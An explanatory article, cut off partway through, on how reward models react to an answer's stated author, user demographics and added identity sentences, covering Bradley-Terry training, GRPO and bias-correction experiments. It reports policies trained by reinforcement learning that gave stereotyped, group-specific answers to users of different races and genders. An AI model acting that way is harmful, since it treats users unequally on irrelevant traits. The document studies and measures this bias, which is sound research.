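# How reward models respond to changes in an output's origin or context

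## What a reward model sees and how a change of origin or context can reach it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots. Hardly anyone can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. A reward model is trained on many such choices and can then score answers that no person has looked at. In the training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

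Anything that changes the score can affect the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the same answer scores higher when a note credits it to a professor, or lower when the person asking has a foreign-sounding name. Training can pass both reactions on to the chatbot. The credit to a professor is part of the answer's provenance, meaning the facts about where an output came from, including its author, the model that produced it, its date and its sources. The name is part of the context, which is everything in the evaluator's input other than the output itself, such as the question, the user and the stated purpose. Some reactions to these facts are errors, but a careful human reader would share others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the reward model produces the score.

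### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposes a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, describes the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. In the second phase, this model writes two answers to the same prompt, human labellers mark the one they prefer, and the developers fit the reward model to these choices. In the last phase, they optimise the policy against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

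The reward model is often the fine-tuned language model with a linear layer added on top that converts the network's final internal state into a single number. This number is usually written r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer. When preference training begins, the network's weights still contain whatever it learned about authors, experts, dates and machines during pretraining.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

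P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference inside the brackets is the score gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. Put differently, the gap is the logarithm of the odds: at a gap of 1 the formula predicts that about 2.7 people will choose A for every one who chooses B. Training searches for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

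loss = − average of log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

over all comparisons in the dataset. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Each comparison raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the adjustment is larger when the current gap is small or has the wrong sign.

A labeller's choice carries little information, but the score fitted to such choices has to reflect many factors. Zhao gives the example of a medical question with two answers, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing an important caveat. The labeller prefers the first. We can't tell from this choice how much the labeller cared about caution or brevity, or how the same person would judge two longer answers. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what a reward model combines into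 one number: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the annotator's culture, and the interface used for the comparison.

A reward model learns annotators' habits in the same way as it learns their judgements. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who attend to only some of the differences between two answers and otherwise rely on a default, such as preferring familiar formats. If the default is consistent, Bradley-Terry scores can represent it perfectly, and the fitted reward includes it. When the default outweighs the differences the annotators attended to, the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The paper also shows that parameterising the model differently would not help, because without further restrictions many combinations of reward, attention and default explain the same choices equally well.

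### Reward models and LLM judges

Developers and researchers also use LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) given written instructions to compare or grade outputs, often with a list of criteria and a request for reasons. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, counts both kinds of evaluator as reward models and distinguishes scalar ones, which return a number, from generative ones, which write a critique. Hybrids with two output heads do both. It is safer here to use "reward model" only for the scalar kind, because the two kinds differ in ways that affect how they respond to a change of origin or context.

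A judge can be given its criteria in a rubric, whereas a reward model's criteria are in its weights. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), each judge receives the original prompt, all the candidate answers and a rubric that stresses relevance, correctness, clarity and conciseness, and returns a ranking. Anyone can quickly edit that rubric to add that the reader is ten years old or that the judge should disregard the author's name. A reward model has no separate place for such instructions. To have it take account of a ten-year-old reader, someone has to mention the reader's age in the prompt, where it looks like part of the user's request.

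Most reward models score each answer separately, which forces their rankings to be consistent. If A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. Human choices need not follow this rule. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* states that scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. A judge that reads two answers at a time doesn't have this constraint, and its assessment of A may depend on which answer A is compared with.

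Evidence about judges therefore does not carry over to reward models, or the reverse, without a further experiment. But judges can influence reward models through training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large preference dataset from Nvidia, notes that two earlier datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. A reward model trained on such data learns from a judge's verdicts, including any bias the judge has toward answers that resemble its own.

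### Four routes into the evaluator

A reward model computes its score from the text it receives. The same weights and text produce the same score, apart from rounding differences. A judge may return different verdicts on repeated runs, but the probability of each verdict still depends only on its input. An output's origin or context can therefore change the evaluation only by changing the text, which can happen in four ways.

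A change of origin or context can reach a reward model most obviously through words in the prompt, such as a user's mention of being a nurse or an instruction that introduces the text as a school essay. It can also come through a label attached to the output, such as "Author: GPT-4" or "Published in 2019", which states a true or false origin without altering the answer itself. The output can also contain claims, as when the writer of an answer presents themselves as a cardiologist, cites the World Health Organization, or reports having run the tests. Finally, a reader might guess the author from style, including headings, sentence lengths and favorite phrases. Lambert opens his lecture with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, labeled A and B. He asks his students which is better and which model wrote which, and they have only style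 to help them with the second question.

Unlike the other routes, style cannot cause two copies of the same text to score differently. If a student and a chatbot write the identical sentence, both get the same score. When outputs differ, style may explain why one author's answers tend to score higher than another's. The other routes let an experimenter hold the answer fixed, or almost fixed, and vary only what surrounds it.

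Removing a label is also far easier than removing a style. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* strips identifying information from every answer and assigns neutral names such as "Answer 1", but it removes model-specific formatting and stylistic markers only "where possible". Removing a style completely would mean rewriting the answer, and the judge would then be grading a different text.

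A fact that doesn't reach the evaluator by one of the four routes has no effect. If a doctor wrote a paragraph last year and a language model produces the same paragraph today, the evaluator can't respond to the difference unless the input contains some trace of it. Similarly, an evaluator that reacts to the label "written by an AI" is reacting to those words, whoever wrote the text. Experimenters can therefore attach false labels to real answers and measure the effect of the words alone.

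### What the annotators knew about the author

Training on human comparisons can teach a reward model about author labels only if the annotators saw such labels. The descriptions of two open datasets suggest that they did not, though neither states this explicitly.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Annotators chose among six graded options, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, or a seventh if neither response was valid, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use LLM tools. The options identified the responses by number, and Wang and colleagues do not mention showing annotators the models' names.

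PRISM is a dataset of live conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants wrote an opening prompt, received up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on these ratings. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, they write that the identity of the answering model is available only after the fact, and that a reward model has access to it implicitly, through style. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, which reduces the stylistic differences but does not remove them. Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues are an older and widely used collection. According to *Direct Preference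 Optimization*, each of its 170,000 dialogues ends with two answers from a large language model whose identity is unknown even to researchers who work with the data.

Explicit blinding is easier to find in studies that evaluate finished systems than in the documentation of training data. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three human annotators and four model judges compared 150 pairs of answers, labeled "Response A" and "Response B" and shown in random order, without knowing which policy had written which. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students saw an AI-written answer beside a real one from a question-and-answer platform, without being told which was which. The researchers asked them which answer they would endorse and which looked more like the work of a real user. The study deliberately withheld the label, but the students could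 still examine the style of each answer.

Much less is public about commercial reward models. Lambert notes that very few developers release human preference data together with the method behind it, and that the detailed instructions for labellers normally stay inside the laboratory. Based on the published cases, it is plausible that commercial developers also use neutral names.

If the annotators were blind to authorship, labels such as "written by an AI" never appeared in the training inputs. The loss therefore could not directly train a response to them, and a reaction to such a label at test time must have another source. The most likely source is pretraining, in which the network read many texts where people defer to experts or complain about machine-written prose. A label changes the network's internal state, and the linear layer, fitted for other purposes, turns the changed state into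 a different score. Annotators also saw answers that cite authorities and prompts that mention occupations, and their choices about those may generalise to labels. It is not known which source has the larger effect. This explanation is inferred from how reward models are built. Testing it would require training reward models on identical comparisons, starting from several different pretrained networks, and checking whether the reaction to labels changes with the network.

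The comparisons do cover the remaining routes, each in its own way.

| Route | Example | Did annotators see it? | What the comparisons can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | "I am a nurse" | Yes, with the same words above both answers | Which answer suits that prompt |
| Label attached to the output | "Author: GPT-4" | Apparently not | Nothing direct |
| Claim inside the output | "I checked this against the manual" | Yes | Whether annotators favour answers that make such claims |
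| Style | Headings, stock phrases | Yes | Which styles annotators favour, and indirectly which authors |

### Why a raw score change between prompts means little

The first row of the table hides a difficulty of measurement. Both answers in a training comparison stand under the same prompt, so training never sets an answer under one prompt against an answer under another. The loss contains only gaps within a prompt. Take any reward model and add a constant c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, to every score it gives under prompt x. The new gap is

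[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and the constant has gone. Every predicted preference stays as it was, and so does the loss. Zhao proves this as a proposition and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* contains the same result in another form: two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt belong to one class, and every member of the class predicts the same preferences. They also lead to the same optimal policy under the usual penalised training objective. For anyone who wants to compare scores across prompts the consequence is awkward, and Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, spell it out: nothing guarantees that rewards under different prompts share a common scale.

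In this example with invented numbers, answers A and B are identical under both prompts, but the second prompt adds a fact about the user.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Second prompt | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Second prompt, every score lowered by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |

The added fact raised A's score by 1.0, but it hurt A in the comparison with B, and comparisons are what the model was trained on. B's score rose more, so the predicted preference for A fell from 73% to 62%. Someone who looks only at A's score may conclude that the fact helped A, but the rise means little by itself. The reward model in the last row fits the training data exactly as well as the original and makes the same predictions, yet its score for A falls by 0.5 between the prompts.

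The sounder measure is the gap change, the gap under the second prompt minus the gap under the first:

gap change = [r(x₂, A) − r(x₂, B)] − [r(x₁, A) − r(x₁, B)]

Here the gap change is −0.5 in both versions of the second prompt. Any constant that belongs to a single prompt cancels. Measuring the gap change requires at least two answers and two contexts, so four scores in all, whereas a careless design would use only two. The effect of a gap change also depends on the initial gap. A change of −0.5 reverses the ranking if the lead was 0.3, but if the lead was 5, it lowers the predicted preference only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

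Raw shifts can still be informative. The mathematics allows any constant to be added to a prompt's scores, but a trained network's constants are not random, so a shift in the same direction over hundreds of prompts needs an explanation. Demir and colleagues report such shifts for identical answers when the user's race or gender changes. Raw shifts also matter in practice wherever people compare scores across prompts, for example when they keep only training examples that score above a fixed threshold. In policy training, however, they can have no effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to one prompt and standardises their rewards within that group, which removes a shift common to all of them but not a change in which answers the reward model prefers. Demir and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favours a warm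 tone when the prompt names one group of people and a plain list when it names another. GRPO will teach the policy to answer differently for the two groups.

When the changed words are in the output, both versions can be scored under the same prompt. For example, an answer with the line "Source: a cardiologist" can be compared directly with the same answer without it, because the free constant in the scores for that prompt cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the line is in the prompt instead, the two scores come from different prompts, and their constants may not cancel. Pairwise verdicts from LLM judges have no free constant, so one can directly count how often a new context reverses them.

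### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A change in the gap shows that the evaluator's preference changed. Whether it should have changed is a separate judgement, which can be wrong in either direction.

An evaluator is over-sensitive when its score or verdict changes with a fact that should not matter to the task. For example, someone asks how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt and signs the message "Maria". The evaluator should not prefer different instructions if the same message is signed "Mark", because the stain and the fabric are the same.

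Under-sensitivity is the opposite failure, in which a preference stays the same after a change that should affect it. If someone asks for a birthday cake recipe and adds that a guest has a severe nut allergy, an evaluator that still ranks the almond cake above the plain sponge is under-sensitive. Raw scores can hide this. Suppose the almond cake scores 3.0 and the sponge 2.0 without the allergy, and 1.0 and 0.0 with it. Both scores drop by 2.0, which looks like a strong reaction, but the gap is still 1.0, so the predicted preference for the almond cake is still 73%.

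Verhoeven and colleagues cite some earlier studies that found reward models insensitive to features that cause human preferences, and others that found them sensitive to features that merely accompany those preferences. One model can have both faults, and a crude fix for one can worsen the other. For example, a reward model that ignored everything about the user would treat Maria and Mark alike, but it would also miss the allergy.

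For this reason, Demir and colleagues sort their test prompts before measuring anything. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the race or gender they mention. A pair is invariant if both versions should receive the same response, dependent if a correct response requires the demographic information, and agnostic if either treatment is acceptable. They apply their corrective training only to the invariant pairs, and report that responses to dependent pairs keep their quality. They developed the sorting rules with domain experts, but still describe the rules as contestable normative claims.

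Facts about origin are at least as hard to sort into relevant and irrelevant. The author's name does not affect whether a proof is valid, so an evaluator that can follow the proof should ignore the name. But if the evaluator cannot check a statement about a safe drug dose, whether it came from a pharmacologist or an anonymous forum post is evidence about whether it is true.

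## The same answer scored for different people

A woman and a man who ask how a fixed-rate mortgage works should get the same explanation. Demir and colleagues call this requirement counterfactual invariance: if a feature of the prompt has no bearing on the request, changing it should leave the substance and tone of the response as they were. They write the condition as

P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

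where x and x′ are two versions of a prompt, Y is the policy's answer, and H(Y) stands for the answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Names and pronouns may differ. Nobody has a general procedure for computing H from free text, so Demir and colleagues use a reward model's score in its place. The substitution works only as far as the reward model itself ignores the irrelevant feature.

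They built 2,582 prompt pairs from four public sources of health questions, everyday requests and facts about public figures. The two versions differ in race (black or white) in 1,636 pairs and in gender (female or male) in 946. One language model wrote the pairs and another sorted them into three classes. The 1,737 invariant pairs include requests for cooking instructions. The 379 dependent pairs include requests for notable female or male filmmakers, where the two lists have to differ. The remaining 466 pairs are agnostic, such as requests for advice before a blind date.

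### Identical answers under two prompts

To isolate how the reward model's scores change with the prompt, Demir and colleagues used a small language model to generate 16 answers to each prompt in the invariant pairs. They scored each answer under both versions of its prompt with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model. They kept only answers without racial or gendered words that would need swapping, so the text was identical under both prompts.

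| | Race pairs | Gender pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score difference (white minus black, male minus female) | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Mean size of the difference, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt gave the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean difference for answers sampled under the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Mean difference for answers sampled under the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

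The most striking figures, the average advantage of about 0.24 and the favoured rates of 69% and 74%, could all arise if the reward model added a fixed amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt. They are evidence that the model reacts systematically to the words "white" and "male", but they do not show that it would rank any two answers differently for a man and a woman.

The prompt-constant argument does not undermine the difference between the last two rows. Moving from the black to the white prompt adds 0.331 to the reward for answers written for the white prompt, but only 0.153 for answers written for the black one. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the constants and shows that the reward gap between the two kinds of answer changes by 0.178 on average. For gender, the change is 0.291. If two such answers tied under one prompt, these changes would give the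 answer written for the other prompt a predicted preference of about 54% for race and 57% for gender under that other prompt. Demir and colleagues report half of each change, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, as an "own-prompt bonus", the extra reward an answer receives under the prompt it was sampled for.

The bonus is small, and the cancellation is exact only if both versions of a pair contribute the same number of answers, which may not be true after the filtering. But the bonus appears in answers that contain no demographic words to swap, so the reward model must be responding to some match between the prompt and the answer's content or tone. On these pairs, that match should not depend on race or gender.

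### How a score shift passes into a trained policy

Demir and colleagues trained their policies with GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each answer in a group written to the same prompt, the algorithm computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, the critic, to predict a baseline for the reward. GRPO takes its baseline from the group instead, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains.

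Suppose the policy has written three answers to a request for help: a plain list, a mixed answer and a warm letter. The rewards here are invented.

| | Rewards (list, mixed, warm) | Group mean | Advantages (list, mixed, warm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names a man | 2.00, 1.50, 1.00 | 1.50 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Prompt names a woman, every reward 0.24 lower | 1.76, 1.26, 0.76 | 1.26 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
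| Prompt names a woman, preference changed | 1.40, 1.50, 1.60 | 1.50 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

Lowering every reward by 0.24 has no effect on training, because the group mean falls by the same amount. But when the reward model prefers the warm letter for the woman, the policy learns to write letters to her and lists to him. An audit that compared only average scores would miss this, because the average reward is the same under both prompts.

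Because of the division by the standard deviation, the warm letter's lead of only 0.2 points in the last row gives it as large an advantage as the list got from a lead of a full point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers, where groups with little variation receive more weight. It mentions a proposal to drop the division, though this would give less weight to hard questions that the policy almost always gets wrong. Without the division, a uniform shift would still cancel, and a slight preference for one style would have only a small effect. In real groups of 16 answers, other differences in quality usually add to the spread, so a small demographic preference won't normally dominate as it does in this example.

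The cancellation also weakens a stronger claim about users. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) conclude that a policy trained with the reward model ArmoRM-8B would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, and that one trained with Skywork's 8B model would learn to neglect them. They had GPT-4o write one answer to each of 127 questions, and three reward models scored each answer without any information about the user and under six psychological profiles. Compared with no profile, the profile of an anxious, distressed user raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered Skywork's by 1.12.

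One answer per question cannot support that conclusion, because the shift could be the same for every answer to a prompt, in which case GRPO removes it. Each reward model also moved in the same direction for all six profiles, including that of a confident achiever, so much of the shift may come from having a long profile in the input. Harry and colleagues also treat any change of score as an error, although they wrote 50 of the questions as dilemmas where the appropriate advice depends on the user's psychology. On those dilemmas, a lower score could be right for an answer written without knowledge of the user.

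### What ordinary reinforcement learning did

Demir and colleagues observed the effect on a policy directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person. The resulting model was not very helpful, but it treated the groups nearly alike. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with plain GRPO against the Skywork reward model, using only invariant pairs, so whenever a prompt named a race or gender, the answer should have ignored it.

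Both helpfulness and the differences between groups increased. The policy trained with plain GRPO had the largest gap of all the trained models on DiscrimEval, which measures how the odds of a "yes" in decisions such as approving a loan change with the person's race or gender. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions from the Difference Awareness benchmark that require equal treatment.

The change is visible in the policy's free-text answers. When a user asked how to help their white grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the policy gave general advice. For a black grandmother, it recommended "culturally competent" support and searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". When asked about a typical female chef's schooling, it also said that women excel at plant-based cuisine and cited a statistic about mentorship.

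Three LLM judges rated whether such answers would keep the same advice, assumed user ability and tone after a swap, and whether they avoided unsolicited remarks about the person's group. Plain GRPO lowered the ratings on every criterion. Each judge saw only one of the two answers and had to imagine the other case. On the invariant pairs, all three judges gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only fair (weighted kappa of 0.26). Averages over many pairs are therefore more reliable than single ratings, which are noisy.

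The reward distributions suggest that the own-prompt bonus is part of the cause. Demir and colleagues took the answers to the male prompt, changed the gendered words, and scored them under the female prompt alongside the answers written for that prompt. The two distributions nearly coincided before reinforcement learning. They had separated after plain GRPO, because the policy had learned to produce answers that earned higher rewards for only one group. Training can amplify a small bonus in this way, because it makes answers that fit the named group slightly better more likely, and the next samples are drawn from the updated policy.

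The experiment has no run with a reward model blind to race and gender, so some of the separation could have another source. For example, reinforcement learning may have brought back associations from pretraining that the fine-tuning had suppressed. But changing only the reward reduced the differences, which suggests the reward signal contributed.

Multiple-choice testing could have missed the problem. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit stereotypes, the policy trained with plain GRPO was more accurate than the model it started from when the text gave enough information to answer, and less biased when it did not.

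### Four corrections

All four corrections Demir and colleagues tested leave the reward model unchanged and connect the two versions of a prompt during training.

At each position in an answer, *Response Matching* compares the probabilities that the policy assigns to the next word under x and under x′, and adds a penalty when they differ. The penalty is 0.1 times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she". A low average divergence does not guarantee similar answers, because one inserted phrase can change the rest of the answer. When asked about the role of a male change-management executive, a policy trained this way described an ordinary management job. When asked about a female executive, it began much the same way but then made her a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion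 Champion". The average divergence for this pair was below 0.01.

The remaining corrections compare rewards, so that a harmless paraphrase costs nothing. *Reward Symmetrization* gives each answer the average of two scores:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

The function τ swaps demographic words by fixed rules, turning "she can call her doctor" into "he can call his doctor" and leaving "Black Friday" alone. An answer that scores well only under its own prompt loses credit. GRPO still removes any prompt constants, since they add the same amount to every average in the group. However, averaging does not penalise unequal scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6 and beats one that scores 5 under both. In practice, this correction reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the policy added whole paragraphs about the user's group. A woman who asked about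 mortgages read that women often prefer fixed rates and face career interruptions, while a man who asked the same question got only the explanation. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts.

*Reward Expectation Matching* tries to equalise the average reward of the two versions. If μ is the expected reward of the policy's answers to x and μ′ that of its answers to x′, training minimises

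½ (μ − μ′)²

in addition to pursuing high reward. To turn this into a reward for single answers, Demir and colleagues differentiate it. Each answer then receives a correction that depends on the gap between the averages and on how far the answer lies above or below the others in its group:

corrected reward = standardised reward − 0.1 × (mean of the others in the group − mean of the other version's group) × (own reward − mean of the others in the group)

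The sign reverses for the other version of the prompt. The formula leaves the answer's own reward out of its group's mean, because an answer that influenced both the estimated gap and its own weight would bias the update.

If the reward model's prompt constant adds 0.24 to every score under the white prompt, a policy that treats both groups identically still shows a gap of 0.24. The objective then pushes this policy away from equal treatment by favouring lower-scoring answers for white users and higher-scoring ones for black users. The pressure is slight, since an answer under the white prompt that scored one point above the others in its group would lose 0.1 × 0.24 × 1 = 0.024. Demir and colleagues found that policies trained this way still changed the substance of their answers and brought in themes of identity and diversity for one group only.

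*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* removes the constants by making each comparison under a single prompt:

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Here y is an answer to x, y′ is an answer to x′, and E is the average over the policy's answers. If x names a woman, the left-hand term compares the scores of the answers she received with the scores that the answers given to men, with the gendered words changed, would have received under her prompt. Anything the reward model adds to every score under the female prompt is in both averages, so it cancels. The right-hand term makes the same comparison under the male prompt.

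This version received the highest ratings from the LLM judges. Its remaining failures were mostly disclaimers such as "male or female" and other unrequested remarks. For the grandmother's Medicare plan, it scored 95 out of 100, compared with 47 for plain GRPO. All the methods earned similar rewards on held-out prompts that mention no demographic group, so the improvement caused little loss of general quality as Skywork measures it.

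None of the four restored the near-equal treatment of the starting model. After training with the transformed version, the reward gap between answers written for one group and adapted answers written for the other was still 0.41 to 0.97, and the DiscrimEval gap grew under every method. Strengthening the correction from 0.1 to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but reduced the Skywork reward, the accuracy on questions that require equal treatment, and the judges' ratings. The function τ also ignores names and other implicit cues, so a policy could keep treating Maria and Mark differently with little correction.

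### Prompts where the difference matters

In a second set of experiments, Demir and colleagues mixed invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts. They corrected only the invariant pairs, with either Reward Symmetrization or the transformed version of Reward Expectation Matching, and used the ordinary standardised reward for the rest.

On dependent prompts, the judges rated whether the answer used the demographic information well and avoided stereotypes. Training with plain GRPO lowered these ratings, mainly for judgement and tone, while both corrections kept them near the starting level. Policies trained with the corrections still used the information about as much as those trained with plain GRPO. Answers to agnostic prompts, which the mixed training left out, also received better ratings with the corrections, whether the judges applied the criteria for invariant or dependent prompts.

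The benchmark results are less favourable. On Difference Awareness questions that require different treatment, plain GRPO and Reward Symmetrization gained accuracy, while the transformed version stayed below both. The transformed version did better on questions that require equal treatment, where the other two methods lost accuracy during training. This looks like a trade-off between over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity, at least in multiple-choice form. The DiscrimEval gap ended at the same level under all three methods, so the mixed training gave no protection on yes-or-no decisions even though it improved the free-text answers.

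### When the answer states an identity

In an earlier experiment on race and gender, the identity was that of the person answering. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of answers and measured how preferences changed. The method section and formulas show that the question stayed the same, although the abstract's term "query prefixes" suggests that the sentence came before the question. Demir and colleagues correctly describe it as a statement added to the response. Of the routes distinguished earlier, this is a claim inside the output, so a prompt constant cannot explain the results.

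Most reward models score one answer at a time, but those of Kumar and colleagues take the question and both answers together and return a single score. The model scores each pair in both orders and prefers the answer that came first in the higher-scoring order. Each input therefore contained two copies of an answer that differed only in the added sentence. This may make the sentence more conspicuous than it would be to a reward model that scores each answer alone.

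Kumar and colleagues define two measures. *Auto-influence* measures how consistently a prefix helps. They attach different prefixes to two copies of the same answer and count how often the model prefers one prefix. An unbiased model would choose each half the time, and the winrate deviation is the distance from 50%. *Cross-influence* measures whether a prefix helps enough to outweigh the content. They attach prefixes to two different answers, one of which people had preferred, and record the change in how often the model picks the human-preferred one.

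They examined one reward model in detail. It was built on Llama 2 7B and trained on comments from Reddit's legal advice forum, with upvotes used to measure preference. When two answers were identical except for a prefix, the model preferred the one beginning "I am a woman." to the one without a prefix 98.8% of the time, and to the one beginning "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. It preferred the answer beginning "I am black." to the one without a prefix 99.4% of the time, and to the one beginning "I am white." 79.4% of the time. Without prefixes, the model agreed with the recorded preferences 79.05% of the time. Gender prefixes changed that agreement as follows.

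| Prefix on the preferred answer | Prefix on the other answer | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Woman | −18.0 |
| Man | Woman | −9.2 |
| Woman | Woman | −0.1 |
| Woman | Man | +5.8 |
| Woman | None | +9.0 |

The prefix almost always decided the preference between otherwise identical answers, but it caused a loss of at most 18 points when the answers differed. It acts as a small, consistent bonus that decides close cases. Adding it to both answers changed almost nothing.

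The pattern held across seven pretrained models, from OPT with 350 million parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion. On the legal advice data, the average winrate deviation for gender was between 0.36 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5, and the average change in agreement was between 4 and 14 points. Kumar and colleagues also used data from three other Reddit forums and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. On the human resources forum, putting "man" on the preferred answer and "woman" on the other reduced one model's agreement to 47%, below chance.

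Which version of the answer scored higher depended on the data. Reward models trained on Reddit scored "woman" above "man", and generally "black" above "Hispanic" and "Hispanic" above "white", with the answer that had no prefix last. On Anthropic's dialogues, where a machine wrote the answers, the answer with no prefix scored above both gender prefixes, and "white" tended to score above "black". A chatbot calling itself a woman is odd in that setting, so the lower scores for gender prefixes may be partly reasonable.

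Kumar and colleagues also came close to running a test that could separate the influence of pretraining from that of the preference data. Before preference training, the base models differed. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B favoured the reverse. After training on the same Reddit data, they had similar preferences, more clearly for gender than for race. This suggests that those preferences came mainly from the Reddit comparisons. The evidence applies to self-descriptions in answers, which Reddit users write and other users can vote on. Pretraining could still explain the effect of labels that no annotator saw.

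We can't safely generalise from Skywork's preference for white and male prompts, or from the opposite leaning in the Reddit models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scored sentences that differed only in gendered words and found no common direction of gender bias among the five reward models they analysed in depth. Choosing a model with a higher benchmark score offers little protection, since the correlation between a standard benchmark score and the size of the gender bias was −0.09 across 24 models.

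To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each comparison to the training data, with randomly chosen prefixes before the two answers and the original preference unchanged, so that a prefix did not predict which answer was preferred. In a Llama 2 7B reward model, this greatly reduced the effect of prefixes on agreement with human choices, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Training with race prefixes also somewhat reduced the effect of gender prefixes, and vice versa. The corrected models showed almost no preference between identities, but they clearly preferred answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as an ability to recognise superfluous text, although it is not obvious why training with randomly assigned prefixes would teach a model to penalise them.

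The method assumes that the added sentence never changes which answer people would prefer. That is reasonable for most legal questions. But if someone asks women how they were treated at a particular firm, "I am a woman." shows that the answer comes from someone the question was meant for, and a reward model trained to disregard the sentence would ignore that information.

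## Removing, replacing or reversing the question

Swapping a name in a prompt leaves most of the question unchanged. A harsher test removes the question, replaces it with another or reverses its meaning. If the evaluator still ranks the answers the same way, it is ignoring what the user asked.

It helps to split the score into three parts:

r(x, y) = c(x) + s(y) + m(x, y)

Here c(x) is the prompt's free constant, s(y) is the reward an answer gets under any prompt, for instance for length or polish, and m(x, y) is the reward it gets for suiting this prompt. The gap change between two prompts removes both c and s, leaving only m. A reward model whose m was always zero would rank a pancake recipe and an explanation of income tax in the same order whatever the user asked. Some s is legitimate, because clear writing deserves credit under almost any question.

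### Maths solutions without their problems

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four open models that score solutions to maths problems. These models differ from the reward models discussed so far, because they learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and not from human preferences. Their score r estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and training minimises

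loss = −Σ [z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)]

where z is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. This loss fixes the level of the score, so the problem of the free constant does not arise.

Two of the models come from Skywork and two from RLHFlow, which built both of its models on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the RLHFlow models is an outcome model, which scores the solution as a whole. The other RLHFlow model and both Skywork models are process models, which score each step, and Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step. The problems ranged from school exercises in GSM8K to competition problems in OlympiadBench.

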